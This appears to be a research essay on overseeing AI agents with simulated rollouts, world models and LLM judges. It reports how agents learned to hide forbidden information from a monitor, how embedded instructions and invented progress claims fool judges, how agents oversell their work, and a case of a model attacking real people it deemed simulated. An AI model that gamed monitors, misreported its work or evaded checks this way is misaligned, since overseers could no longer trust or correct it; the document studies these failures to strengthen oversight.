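Farquhar and colleagues deliberately made nationality useful in their invented data. The answer marked as correct always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) only 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it agreed with the marked answer and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that used cash flow and ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

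With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored above 0.4, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary without mentioning it. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, kept the same marked answer, and ran the agent again. Its reward fell sharply. In one pair of summaries, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her as having a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but a thin margin that called for careful consideration when she was English.

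With MONA, the reward for the summary came only from the monitor and didn't depend on the success of the later decision. The agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the source of the approval. A frozen model made a loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Training was still short-sighted, and the frozen model couldn't learn a code. The agent still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model accepted or rejected loans in response to that tone. Swapping the nationality label again exposed the effect.

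The frozen model already reacted to tone, even though the instructions for the decision said that the summary might contain opinions and asked for an independent decision based on the facts. A summary full of doubts makes rejection more likely, as it would with most human readers. Freezing a policy prevents it from adapting to the agent, but also leaves it with the same weaknesses for as long as the agent trains against it.

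The agent's text affected the approval through the simulated decision-maker that read it, before the judge was involved. This is perhaps the most important detail for anyone designing an overseer. The judge simply compared the decision with the marked answer, so no wording could sway it, and making it more sceptical would not have helped.

The experiment is small and artificial. The frozen model takes only one step, and the data was designed to reward the forbidden information. The experiment shows that the problem can arise from ordinary training, without anyone suggesting a code to the model, but not how often it would arise in a task like the migration, where the agent would have to discover which messages make a simulated colleague careless.

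### The dispute over hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues present the loan result as an example of hindsight feedback failing. They recommend letting the overseer judge actions without seeing outcomes, and using other methods to counter flattery and false claims in single answers. Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, because they found that simulated outcomes led to better shopping advice.

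In both the shopping experiment and the loan task, a later decision-maker read the agent's text. In the shopping experiment, this was the simulated customer, who chose a product after talking to the assistant. The loan task also had a standard that the agent's text couldn't change, because Farquhar and colleagues fixed the marked answers in advance. It is therefore only partly right to explain the difference between the two by saying that the shopping outcomes were independent of what the assistant wrote, whereas a later decision-maker read the agent's text in the loan task.

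A better explanation may be what the agent gained by steering that decision. An assistant that talked a customer into buying a television got a good rating if the television met the customer's requirement, which was more or less what the designers wanted. A loan summary got the highest reward when it steered the decision according to nationality, which the designers didn't want. Training encouraged steering in both tasks, but only the loan task consistently rewarded steering towards a bad outcome.

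The overpriced dishwasher fits this explanation. The judge saw facts about it that didn't depend on the assistant's claims, but still had no reason to object. A stronger test would be to give the shopping judge a known bias, such as a preference for expensive brands, and check whether the assistant learned to steer customers towards them.

If this is right, keeping the agent's words out of the forecast of facts is necessary but not enough. The overseer also needs either a measure of the outcome that includes what could go wrong or a simulated decision-maker that the agent can't steer. The database rollout has neither, because its measure of success is the record count and the policy that takes the later steps has just read "All checks passed".

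That doesn't settle which side is right about more capable agents. Farquhar and colleagues worry about agents whose strategies are too complicated for anyone to say afterwards whether the result was good. For such agents, there may be no measure that covers everything important. Hindsight seems the better choice for a television, but it would be unwise to assume that the final report on a year-long reorganization of a company's computer systems measures the right things.

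### Can an overseer foresee a plan without reading it?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized short-sighted training in 2020, five years before MONA, arguing in part that it doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its supervisor. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor rewards each paragraph for its contribution to a future bestseller. The agent plans to include propaganda later in the novel. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, and so reads the propaganda before the agent has written it. The propaganda sways the supervisor into giving the opening a slightly higher reward, and training reinforces the habit of planning such books.

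The supervisor might try to predict only that propaganda will appear, and not its wording. Ngo replied that the supervisor then can't tell whether the propaganda helps the book sell. He argued more generally that any forecast detailed enough to train a very capable agent will also be detailed enough to reproduce the manipulation. To supervise the building of a rocket, for instance, the supervisor would have to foresee which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later.

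Ngo also doubted that short-sighted training produces short-sighted thinking. For any approval function M, one can define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

under which a far-sighted agent has the same best actions as a short-sighted agent maximizing M. Here s′ is the next state and a′ an action available there. An agent that wants the approval of a far-sighted overseer has good reason to work out the distant consequences of its actions, since the overseer will be considering them too.

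Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. He thought the benefit was that a small mistake in somebody's approval of individual actions probably won't make a disastrous strategy optimal, as a small mistake in an ordinary reward can. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that learned to collect points by driving in circles. A person asked to approve each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah also expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, with help from other AI systems, so they might recognize a good action without calculating all its consequences. Ngo thought that approval good enough to train a highly capable agent would in practice come from predicting and evaluating outcomes, and both of them considered this their main disagreement.

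The loan experiment supports Ngo on one point. Shah had suggested that an overseer could wait until events had played out, then approve or disapprove each action. Ngo objected that this restores the agent's incentive to influence the overseer, because an overseer won over by the end will approve all the earlier steps. MONA now rules out approval based on observed consequences, and the loan agent exploited even a simulated consequence.

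Ngo's dilemma is strongest where the agent's text is the product, as with a novel. In the migration, it is easier to separate the details the overseer needs from those that could manipulate it. The overseer has to foresee what happens to accented letters, but it gains nothing from foreseeing the exact wording of the status report. A forecast could therefore predict the records precisely while describing the report only vaguely. Many tasks fall between the two, such as a negotiation by email, where the wording strongly affects the outcome and may also mislead the judge.

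### When the agent recognizes a simulation

An overseer may simulate the agent itself despite these incentives, to learn what this particular agent would do. The forecast is then useful only if the agent behaves in the simulation as it would in reality. An agent that notices it is dealing with a world model might compare every record in the rollout but skip that check on the real server.

A monitor on the real server might catch the difference, but the overseer shouldn't rely on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release model tests, reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

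Recent models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and some evidence links this suspicion to their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts how Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for such awareness inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. The judge linked the model's internal treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without such an estimate, an overseer can't correct a rollout for the agent's suspicion.

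A more realistic world model would help only up to a point, because an agent could infer from how the overseer works that it is probably in a simulation. Suppose the overseer simulates fifty migration plans for ten steps each and then runs one plan for ten real steps. Since 500 of the 510 steps are simulated, an agent that knew this would be right to think, at a typical step, that its actions were simulated, however convincing the server's responses looked.

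An agent can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. An agent used to constant rehearsal might reason in the same way and treat the real deletion of a database as another rehearsal.

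Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says it believes nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight, since an agent that suspects a test has a reason to behave well. If the simulated agent deletes the old database before comparing any names, the overseer should block the script or ask for a safer plan. If the agent compares all the names first, the overseer has learned that it knows how to check the records, but still needs a way to make sure it does so on the real server.

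## Choosing the simulator and deciding what it is told

The world model supplies the responses in a rollout no matter who takes the later steps, and the agent's action can mislead that model before the judge reads anything.

Imgrund and colleagues, who described the clean-up script that deleted system programs, also measured how easily scripts can cause wrong predictions. They considered an outside attacker who plants a harmful script that the world model wrongly predicts to be safe. The same errors would mislead an overseer whose agent wrote the script by accident, or because it had learned in training that scripts like this get approved.

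### Seven hundred short scripts

The test has 700 short terminal scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. A free language model wrote them, to imitate an attacker with little money. Two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), predicted what each script would have printed after 30 seconds and its exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. Imgrund and colleagues then ran the scripts in a sandbox and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real result exactly.

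| What the scripts test | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | CWM: exit code | CWM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Embedded instructions | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Running time | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance and the order of events | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge of the system | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| State of the outside world | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
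| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

Qwen-AgentWorld's 91% accuracy on exit codes is not much better than the 87% a world model would have scored by always predicting success, since 612 of the 700 scripts finished without an error. On those 612, Qwen-AgentWorld got the exit code right 97% of the time and CWM 88%. On the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, they were right 49% and 1% of the time. On the 13 that ended in an ordinary error, they were right 31% and 8% of the time, though 13 scripts are too few to conclude much. Both models lean towards predicting success, which is the wrong bias for an overseer that runs the simulation mainly to find out about failures.

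The predicted running times were also too optimistic. Imgrund and colleagues reran the computation scripts with a one-hour limit and asked the world models how long each script would take. Both models' predictions were too low in 95% of cases. CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts and Qwen-AgentWorld for 19%, while 21% of the scripts were still running after an hour. In one case Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct answer to a well-known calculation that the real script hadn't finished within the hour, perhaps because the answer was in its training data.

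This could easily matter in the database migration. Suppose the script allows ten minutes for copying and then switches the website to the new database, but the copy takes longer than that. A world model that predicts the copy will take seconds will show the website switching to a complete database, when it would really switch to an incomplete one.

The accuracy figures come from exact matching, a strict test in which a wrong clock time in a harmless line of output counts as much as a missed deletion. They don't estimate how often an overseer would approve something harmful. Imgrund and colleagues also wrote the scripts to be hard. They chose not to publish a complete attack on a working system, and they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model.

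### Embedded instructions did less harm than missing facts

Instructions hidden in a script were the least dangerous category, even though they work well on ordinary language models. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the output of 96% of these scripts, compared with 5% of scripts that depended on the state of the outside world. Even CWM did better in this category than in any other.

The two models still differ a lot. In one script, the comments called for an error message regardless of the calculation's result. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the calculated number, while CWM predicted the error message. Qwen-AgentWorld usually ignored such comments, and its reasoning traces sometimes flagged them as a possible attempt at manipulation. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a model trained to simulate results learns to attend only to what affects them, and comments have almost no effect on what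 a program does. That may explain Qwen-AgentWorld's behaviour, but it doesn't explain CWM's. The comparison also wasn't quite fair to CWM, which has no official prompt for simulating terminals and was run with Qwen-AgentWorld's.

After this study, an overseer should probably worry more about missing facts, but it should still worry about instructions. A cheap model wrote the instructions in the study in one attempt, whereas an agent that trains against one particular world model gets many thousands of attempts to find wording that works on it.

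### Which errors better training could remove

Imgrund and colleagues regard three of the seven weaknesses as fixable. Both models miscounted when reproducing very long outputs, and sometimes repeated themselves until they hit their length limit. CWM was also misled by code structure. When a familiar search routine contained a bug that made it run forever, CWM predicted the correct version's output, while Qwen-AgentWorld detected the bug. The third weakness is following embedded instructions. Adversarial training, which includes such attacks among the training examples, should help.

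The other four are harder. No world model can estimate every running time, because no method can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. But many ordinary scripts have predictable running times, and the overseer can stop a real script that overruns its forecast, although Imgrund and colleagues warn that stopping a script halfway may leave the system in an unexpected state.

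Chance is a problem because a single prediction shows only one of several possible results. When a script started several processes at once, Qwen-AgentWorld tended to predict that they would finish in the order the script listed them. Someone who knew this could write a script that does harm only when the processes finish in a different order. Both models also made a mistake about the outside world, predicting that a network connection was up when it didn't exist in the sandbox. In its reasoning trace, Qwen-AgentWorld based this prediction on what is typical of such systems.

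Missing knowledge is only partly a fundamental problem. One script used a command option that had appeared in a recent software release. Both models had information about the option and predicted that the command would work, but it failed because the sandbox ran an older release. More training on recent software wouldn't have helped, but giving the models the version number might have, just as providing the new server's text setting might have helped with the accented letters.

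### When every line of the forecast is right

A world model that made none of these errors could still mislead the judge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the correct prediction is a picture that looks as if the diamond were still there. An overseer that picks actions by their predicted pictures may well pick one that leads to this theft.

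A terminal window is a camera of this kind. In the migration, the script really would print "All checks passed", and the record counts would match. A world model that predicted these lines perfectly would get full marks in the 700-script test without revealing the question marks to the judge. The overseer therefore has to decide what to look at in the simulation. It could have the world model show a few records with accented names, whether or not the agent would have checked them.

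### Simulated people are too easy to deal with

Some consequences depend on people, such as how customers respond to an email about the move. The usual method is to tell a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier as evidence of excessive politeness, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. All of them dealt with the same customer-service agent on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

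The difference made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who gave all the relevant details at once and rarely got angry. Among people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem in a small trial, where a prompt based on the study's own findings lowered GPT-5-mini's score on the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

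Simulated customers are also poor judges of the service. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like and reported being much more willing to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. An overseer that simulates a customer would do better to look at what the customer does than to ask whether they were satisfied.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulator. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that some of the models with the most training as assistants, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, behave least like real users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading models played the customer, but 63.6% of the time when people did. With models trained specifically to imitate users, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of its rate with people. The 63.6%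 figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If it comes from the same conversations, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer.

The choice of simulator alone can change the verdict. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, which moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. The hardest tasks never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, though some of that gap was inevitable because the researchers had picked those tasks for failing in all five simulated runs. Simulated success rates were also off by an average of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared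 with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

Predicting whether an email will reassure or alarm people is even harder for an overseer, because it involves predicting a change of mind. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in the UK read comments on three topics and then asked six models to predict each person's new opinion. The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Five of the six models showed no consistent bias when they were given the person's earlier opinion. Without it, their predictions failed. Since each round of a simulation starts from the opinions the last round produced, Pohl and colleagues expect long simulations to drift away from what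 real people would think.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments persuade. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.079 and 0.178. New content and assertive language did more to persuade people, while formatting and staying close to the topic did more to persuade the models. The models were also harder to persuade when they observed the exchange from outside than when they played the person. The overseer could therefore get a different forecast for the same email depending on whether it asks the model "what would this customer think?" or tells it "you are this customer".

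### Can an agent exploit an agreeable customer?

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent trained with sycophantic simulated users may learn to win their approval and neglect the task. The clearest experiment on this is in *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained a customer-service agent with simulated customers. One version kept the customer's replies highly predictable, while the other made them more varied by raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output.

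The agent trained with the predictable customer got higher rewards and learned faster. It also kept doing well when tested with the model that had played the customer in training. But when a different model played the customer, the agent's performance on shopping tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the varied customer got lower rewards in training, but its performance held up with the new model and eventually passed the other agent's.

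The reward in this experiment depended on whether the database ended up in the right state, so flattering the customer did not directly raise it. The agent seems to have learned how to get useful replies from one particular model. This resembles the loan experiment, where the summary steered a simulated decision-maker and the agent could not directly change the final score. The study infers the exploitation from the fall in performance, though, and doesn't identify the phrases responsible.

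*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It trained a model to write strategies that a simulator then interpreted and scored. When shown 441 pairs of plans, each with one that succeeded and one that failed, the model couldn't reliably say which the simulator would score higher. This suggests that the model hadn't just learned what the simulator scores highly. But training can give a model habits it can't describe, so the result doesn't rule out that it was exploiting the simulator.

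More realistic simulators may help. Phan and colleagues found that agents trained with their simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, no matter which of nine other models played the user in the test. All nine were simulators, so we don't know whether the advantage would hold with human users.

### Simulating a persuasive author

A more faithful simulator would fix many of these problems, but it worsens one of them, the risk that the simulated content sways the judge. Ngo's supervisor had to read the propaganda to predict the novel, and a simulator likewise has to write a persuasive status report to predict one. A crude simulator might only produce "the agent reports success", which contains very little that could sway the judge, whereas a very good one would reproduce the report's reassuring tone and well-chosen details.

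Hubinger and colleagues consider a severe version of this, in which someone asks a predictive model for research that no human is likely to produce, so the model predicts the output of a hostile superintelligence. The model doesn't have to be as clever as the author it imitates. They compare it to a human researcher trying hard to say exactly what such a superintelligence would say. Listening to that person would be unwise, even though they are only human.

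The wording of the overseer's request can also affect what kind of author the predictor simulates. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess played in 1990 probably came from a brilliant human, but one played in 2022 almost certainly came from a machine. A predictor makes the same kind of inference when asked to continue from an unlikely success. If the overseer asks for a rollout in which a difficult migration finishes perfectly within the hour, the predictor is more likely to simulate an unusually capable author, possibly one with aims of its own. It is safer to ask what would happen next without specifying whether the migration succeeds.

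Most of the remedies that Hubinger and colleagues discuss try to keep the predictor imitating humans, for example by describing a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, removing AI-written text from the training data, or requesting only what a human could plausibly write. These don't work well for an overseer, who wants to know what the AI writing the simulated status report would do. Hubinger and colleagues also consider accepting only machine-checkable proofs, but doubt that this would work because few useful outputs take that form. A looser version of this restriction seems practical for the migration. Instead of writing a report, the simulator could fill in fixed fields, such as the number of names that changed and whether the old database still exists.

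A predictor can also go wrong when it recognizes the text as its own writing, because anything it writes next is then a correct prediction of what it would write. This is one reason not to use the agent's own model as the simulator. The agent's own model worked nearly as well as a larger one in the shopping experiment, but there it only had to simulate an outcome, not predict its own later messages.

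A message could also change a predictor's beliefs about its own situation. Suppose the simulator predicts whether a human administrator would approve an action, and a message claims that somebody is running a billion copies of the simulator in which a program that approves everything has replaced the administrator. If the simulator gives this a one-in-a-million chance and counts every copy equally, it should expect about a thousand fake situations for each real one. It would then predict approval, even though a real administrator would delete the message. Training on examples in which people ignore such messages might prevent this, as might a second check that calls in a human whenever there is even a tiny chance that the action is a serious mistake. There is little reason to think that current world models reason this way, but a more capable one might.

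### What to give the simulator and what to withhold

Where a good sandbox exists, the overseer should use it. The script will print "All checks passed" there too, but the overseer can open the new database and read the actual names instead of predicted ones. The sandbox has to match the real system in whatever affects the result. The command that failed in Imgrund and colleagues' sandbox would have worked on a newer machine, and a copy of the new server with an ordinary text setting would hide the damage. A sandbox also contains no customers, so the overseer might run the script there and simulate only the customers.

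An overseer that has to rely on a world model should give it facts about the system. Imgrund and colleagues recommend including the operating system, the processor type, the current load and the time, and letting the world model request more through tools. They didn't measure how much this helps, but there is some evidence that supplying facts helps when simulating people. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) improved the written description of a user by comparing simulated conversations with a real one. The simulation's similarity to the original rose from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10 after one round of corrections, and to 6.10 after ten. An overseer usually has no record of the conversation it wants to predict, so it should expect smaller gains.

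The facts should come from the server or company records, not from the agent, and shouldn't include secrets. A world model keeps the history of a session in its context, so it may still hold a password that has been deleted from the server, and a cleverly written script might get the model to reveal it.

The overseer can settle some unknowns before the simulation by generating any random numbers itself, looking up the date, and putting both into the script. The real run then has to use the same values, or it may take a different path from the one the judge approved.

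Besides withholding the agent's explanations from the simulator, the overseer can strip comments and unused functions from the script, as Imgrund and colleagues recommend. This has almost no downside. The messages the script prints have to stay because they are part of its behaviour.

The simulator can also run without access to the judge's scoring criteria. A simulator that is told the judge checks for matching record counts might make up matching counts when it doesn't have the real ones. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) withholds the criteria in 205 test scenarios. A language model plays the environment and is given its hidden rules but not the scoring criteria, and a different model does the scoring. The paper doesn't compare this design with one in which the simulator sees the criteria, so the precaution is sensible but its benefit hasn't been measured. The design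 also relies on people writing out each scenario beforehand, including what every action returns, and nobody has done that for a company's live server.

Telling the simulator more can be useful. SafePred's forecaster needs the safety rules because it also identifies which ones an action would break, and a simulator that isn't told what matters may omit the accented letters. A reasonable compromise is to tell it which questions to answer without saying which answers would pass. For example, "What do the customers' names look like afterwards?" prompts it to describe the names without revealing how they should look.

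Finally, the overseer can run the simulation several times, which Imgrund and colleagues recommend when the outcome depends on chance. If a harmful order of events has a 5% chance of occurring, ten independent rollouts will still miss it about 60% of the time. Real rollouts may miss it more often, because language models are bad at imitating randomness and may keep returning the same order. Repetition also can't supply a missing fact. If the simulator isn't told the text setting, fifty rollouts could all show perfect names. Several different world models would give more variety, although they may share the same gaps.

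More rollouts also produce more text by the simulated agent, which raises the chance that some of it is manipulative. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about hostile authors. If each independent sample has a probability p of containing manipulative text, such text should be expected after about 1/p samples. If p is one in a thousand, an overseer that simulates fifty migration plans twenty times each should expect about one manipulative text per decision.

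## Choosing what the judge may read: full rollouts, withheld text or summaries

The overseer can choose how much of a rollout the judge reads. In the database migration, it could show the judge all seven entries, remove the ones the agent wrote, or have another model condense the rollout into a short report. Text the judge never reads can't sway it, but that text may contain the only evidence that an action is bad.

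### The same actions with different reasoning

In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues measured how much an agent's written reasoning can change a judge's verdict. They took 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and its reasoning trace, the text in which the agent set out its thinking before each action. A language model then rewrote the reasoning and left everything else unchanged, including whether the task had succeeded, so any change in the verdict had to come from the new text.

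The table covers four of the nine models that judged the records. It gives each model's false acceptance rate (the share of failed attempts it passed) and how many percentage points this rate rose when the new reasoning described progress that hadn't happened.

| Judge | False acceptance, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress | Rise if the judge also gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
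| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

With the original reasoning, GPT-5-mini passed 7.8% of failures, Gemini-2.5-Flash 26.5%, GLM-4.1V 30.6% and two Qwen models just over 35%.

False claims of progress in the agent's reasoning pushed GPT-4o's false acceptance rate above 50% and more than doubled o4-mini's. In one record, the agent chose 31 March as the check-in date when the customer wanted 30 March. Gemini-2.5-Flash first marked this as a failure, but accepted it when the reasoning included a false claim that the agent had chosen the right date, even though the wrong click was still in the record. Changes of style had less effect. More confident wording with no new claims typically raised false acceptance by 5 to 10 points, and more careful wording had a smaller effect.

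Warning judges to rely on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly, helped all four models in the table, but GPT-4o and Pixtral remained easy to fool. Having the judge first list the task's requirements and then check each one helped less consistently. More computation also had limited benefits. When Khalifa and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of four, the relative rise in GPT-4o's rate fell only from about 93% to 84%. Voting cancels random mistakes, but it helps little when the same text misleads the judge most of the time. Increasing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens helped more, reducing the relative rise in its rate from about 36% to 22%.

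The rewrites were deliberate, and most of these judges are now old, but a change of tone in an ordinary agent also had a large effect. Khalifa and colleagues ran two agents on 50 web tasks, one told to describe problems plainly and the other told to sound confident and play problems down. The two succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points.

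The exact rates are less certain than the changes. GPT-5 supplied the answers treated as correct for 500 of the 800 records, and the researchers checked it against one person's labels on 50 tasks. Their reported scores imply that at most four of those 50 tasks were successes.

A judge reading a rollout is in a worse position than these judges, who saw real screenshots, because the system's responses in a rollout are simulated. In the migration example, a judge that followed the warning and trusted only the system's responses might still approve the script, because one of those responses is "All checks passed".

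### How often agents oversell their work

Agents can exaggerate without being told to. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organization Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It counted an agent as overselling if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supported. Claude Opus 5 applied this definition to each session, and a second model argued against every verdict of severe overselling.

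In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, 34.7% contained overselling and 1.8% contained a severe case. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%. In one severe case, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool. Every answer came back empty, but the agent wrote up a dozen decisions as if the user had made them. In a milder case, closer to "Migration verified", an agent listed a new menu link under the heading "Verified working", although a login page had prevented it from seeing the menu.

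The share of sessions with misleading claims differs sixfold between the two collections, so it is hard to name a typical rate. The collections involve different users, tasks and models, and even a long session counted if it contained one misleading claim. Transluce focused mostly on avoiding false alarms in severe cases, so the figures for mild cases are probably less reliable. But even the lower rate is about one session in eighteen, and a faithful simulation of these agents would also contain misleading claims.

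### Withholding the reasoning trace

Removing the reasoning trace prevents it from swaying the judge, which is the effect Khalifa and colleagues measured, but it also makes the agent's actions harder to interpret. When they removed the original reasoning, the share of successful attempts that judges accepted fell for several judges, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. The attempts that judges did accept were not much more likely to be real successes than before.

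*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors that read only an agent's actions with monitors that also read its reasoning. Access to the reasoning helped when the agent stated a hidden side task there but its commands gave no sign of it. The researchers still kept actions alone as their main set-up because the reasoning may be missing or may not reflect what drives the agent.

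*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times before producing each word, reports a larger loss. Monitors that couldn't read the reasoning detected much less. However, the "actions" in the tasks it examines most closely were written answers to questions, and some of these became shorter and left out the explanation that would have given the model away. The loss may be smaller for agents, because a monitor can learn more from a command that deletes a database than from a one-line answer.

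Whether the judge should see the reasoning also depends on which model produced it. If a trusted model takes the later steps of the rollout, its trace explains its own choices and not the agent's, so the judge loses little by not seeing it. If the agent takes those steps, the overseer could give the trace to a separate monitor that can block the action but can't approve it. Persuasive reasoning could then keep the monitor from blocking the action, but it couldn't raise the judge's score.

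### A judge that reads only requests and commands

A widely used product already hides nearly everything the agent writes from the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides whether the coding agent Claude Code may run a command without a person's approval. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the output of earlier commands, which could contain instructions planted by outsiders.

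Anthropic compared this design with two others. A judge that also read the agent's messages and the command outputs did worse on real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A judge that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The chosen design let through 17% of those real dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Removing the agent's prose doesn't help with these mistakes because the ambiguity is in the user's words.

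This judge also can't trace where the agent's information came from. If the agent cancels a computing job by its ID number, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

Facts from the system can replace some of the information the judge loses when it can't read what the agent wrote. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the judge initially missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The judge now also sees whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that could destroy it.

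In the same document, Anthropic compares the judge with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the judge. The testers grew less careful as requests accumulated, blocking about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. If an overseer sends long rollouts to a person for approval, similar lapses are likely. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the judge decided on one action at a time without any simulated future.

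### Withholding the agent's claims of success

The overseer could keep the agent's commands in the rollout but remove its claims about how well they worked. In the migration, it would remove the status report in entry 7 and the message in entry 2. The judge would still see a script that copies records, a matching count and a command that deletes the old database. It would lose nothing useful, and without the reassuring text it may be more likely to ask why a matching count was enough to justify the deletion.

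Entry 7 is easy to find because the agent wrote it. Entry 2 looks like neutral output, so an overseer that filters by author would let it through. Searching the script for the same sentence would catch it, but a script can also assemble a message from pieces or write it to a log that a later command opens. A safer rule is to treat everything the script prints as the agent's text. The judge would then rely only on responses to requests the overseer chose, such as displaying twenty customers with accented names.

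Some of what an agent says about its work is useful, particularly when it admits a gap. A note that nobody had compared the names would be the most valuable line in the rollout. The overseer would do better to pass on only the bare fact ("names not compared") than to let the whole admission through, because the agent's explanation can mislead the judge. One of the rewrites that Khalifa and colleagues tested blamed the agent's difficulties on invented faults in the website, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's false acceptance rate by 7.8 points. Judges sometimes took such an excuse as a reason to count an unfinished task as a success.

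Removing claims doesn't help the judge notice what the agent failed to do. Transluce found misleading omissions harder to detect than active misbehaviour, because the judge has to check the whole session to find that a step is missing.

### Withholding what the verdict leads to

A rollout may reveal how the verdict would affect the agent. The simulated agent might, for example, tell a colleague that the company will replace it if the overseer rejects another of its plans.

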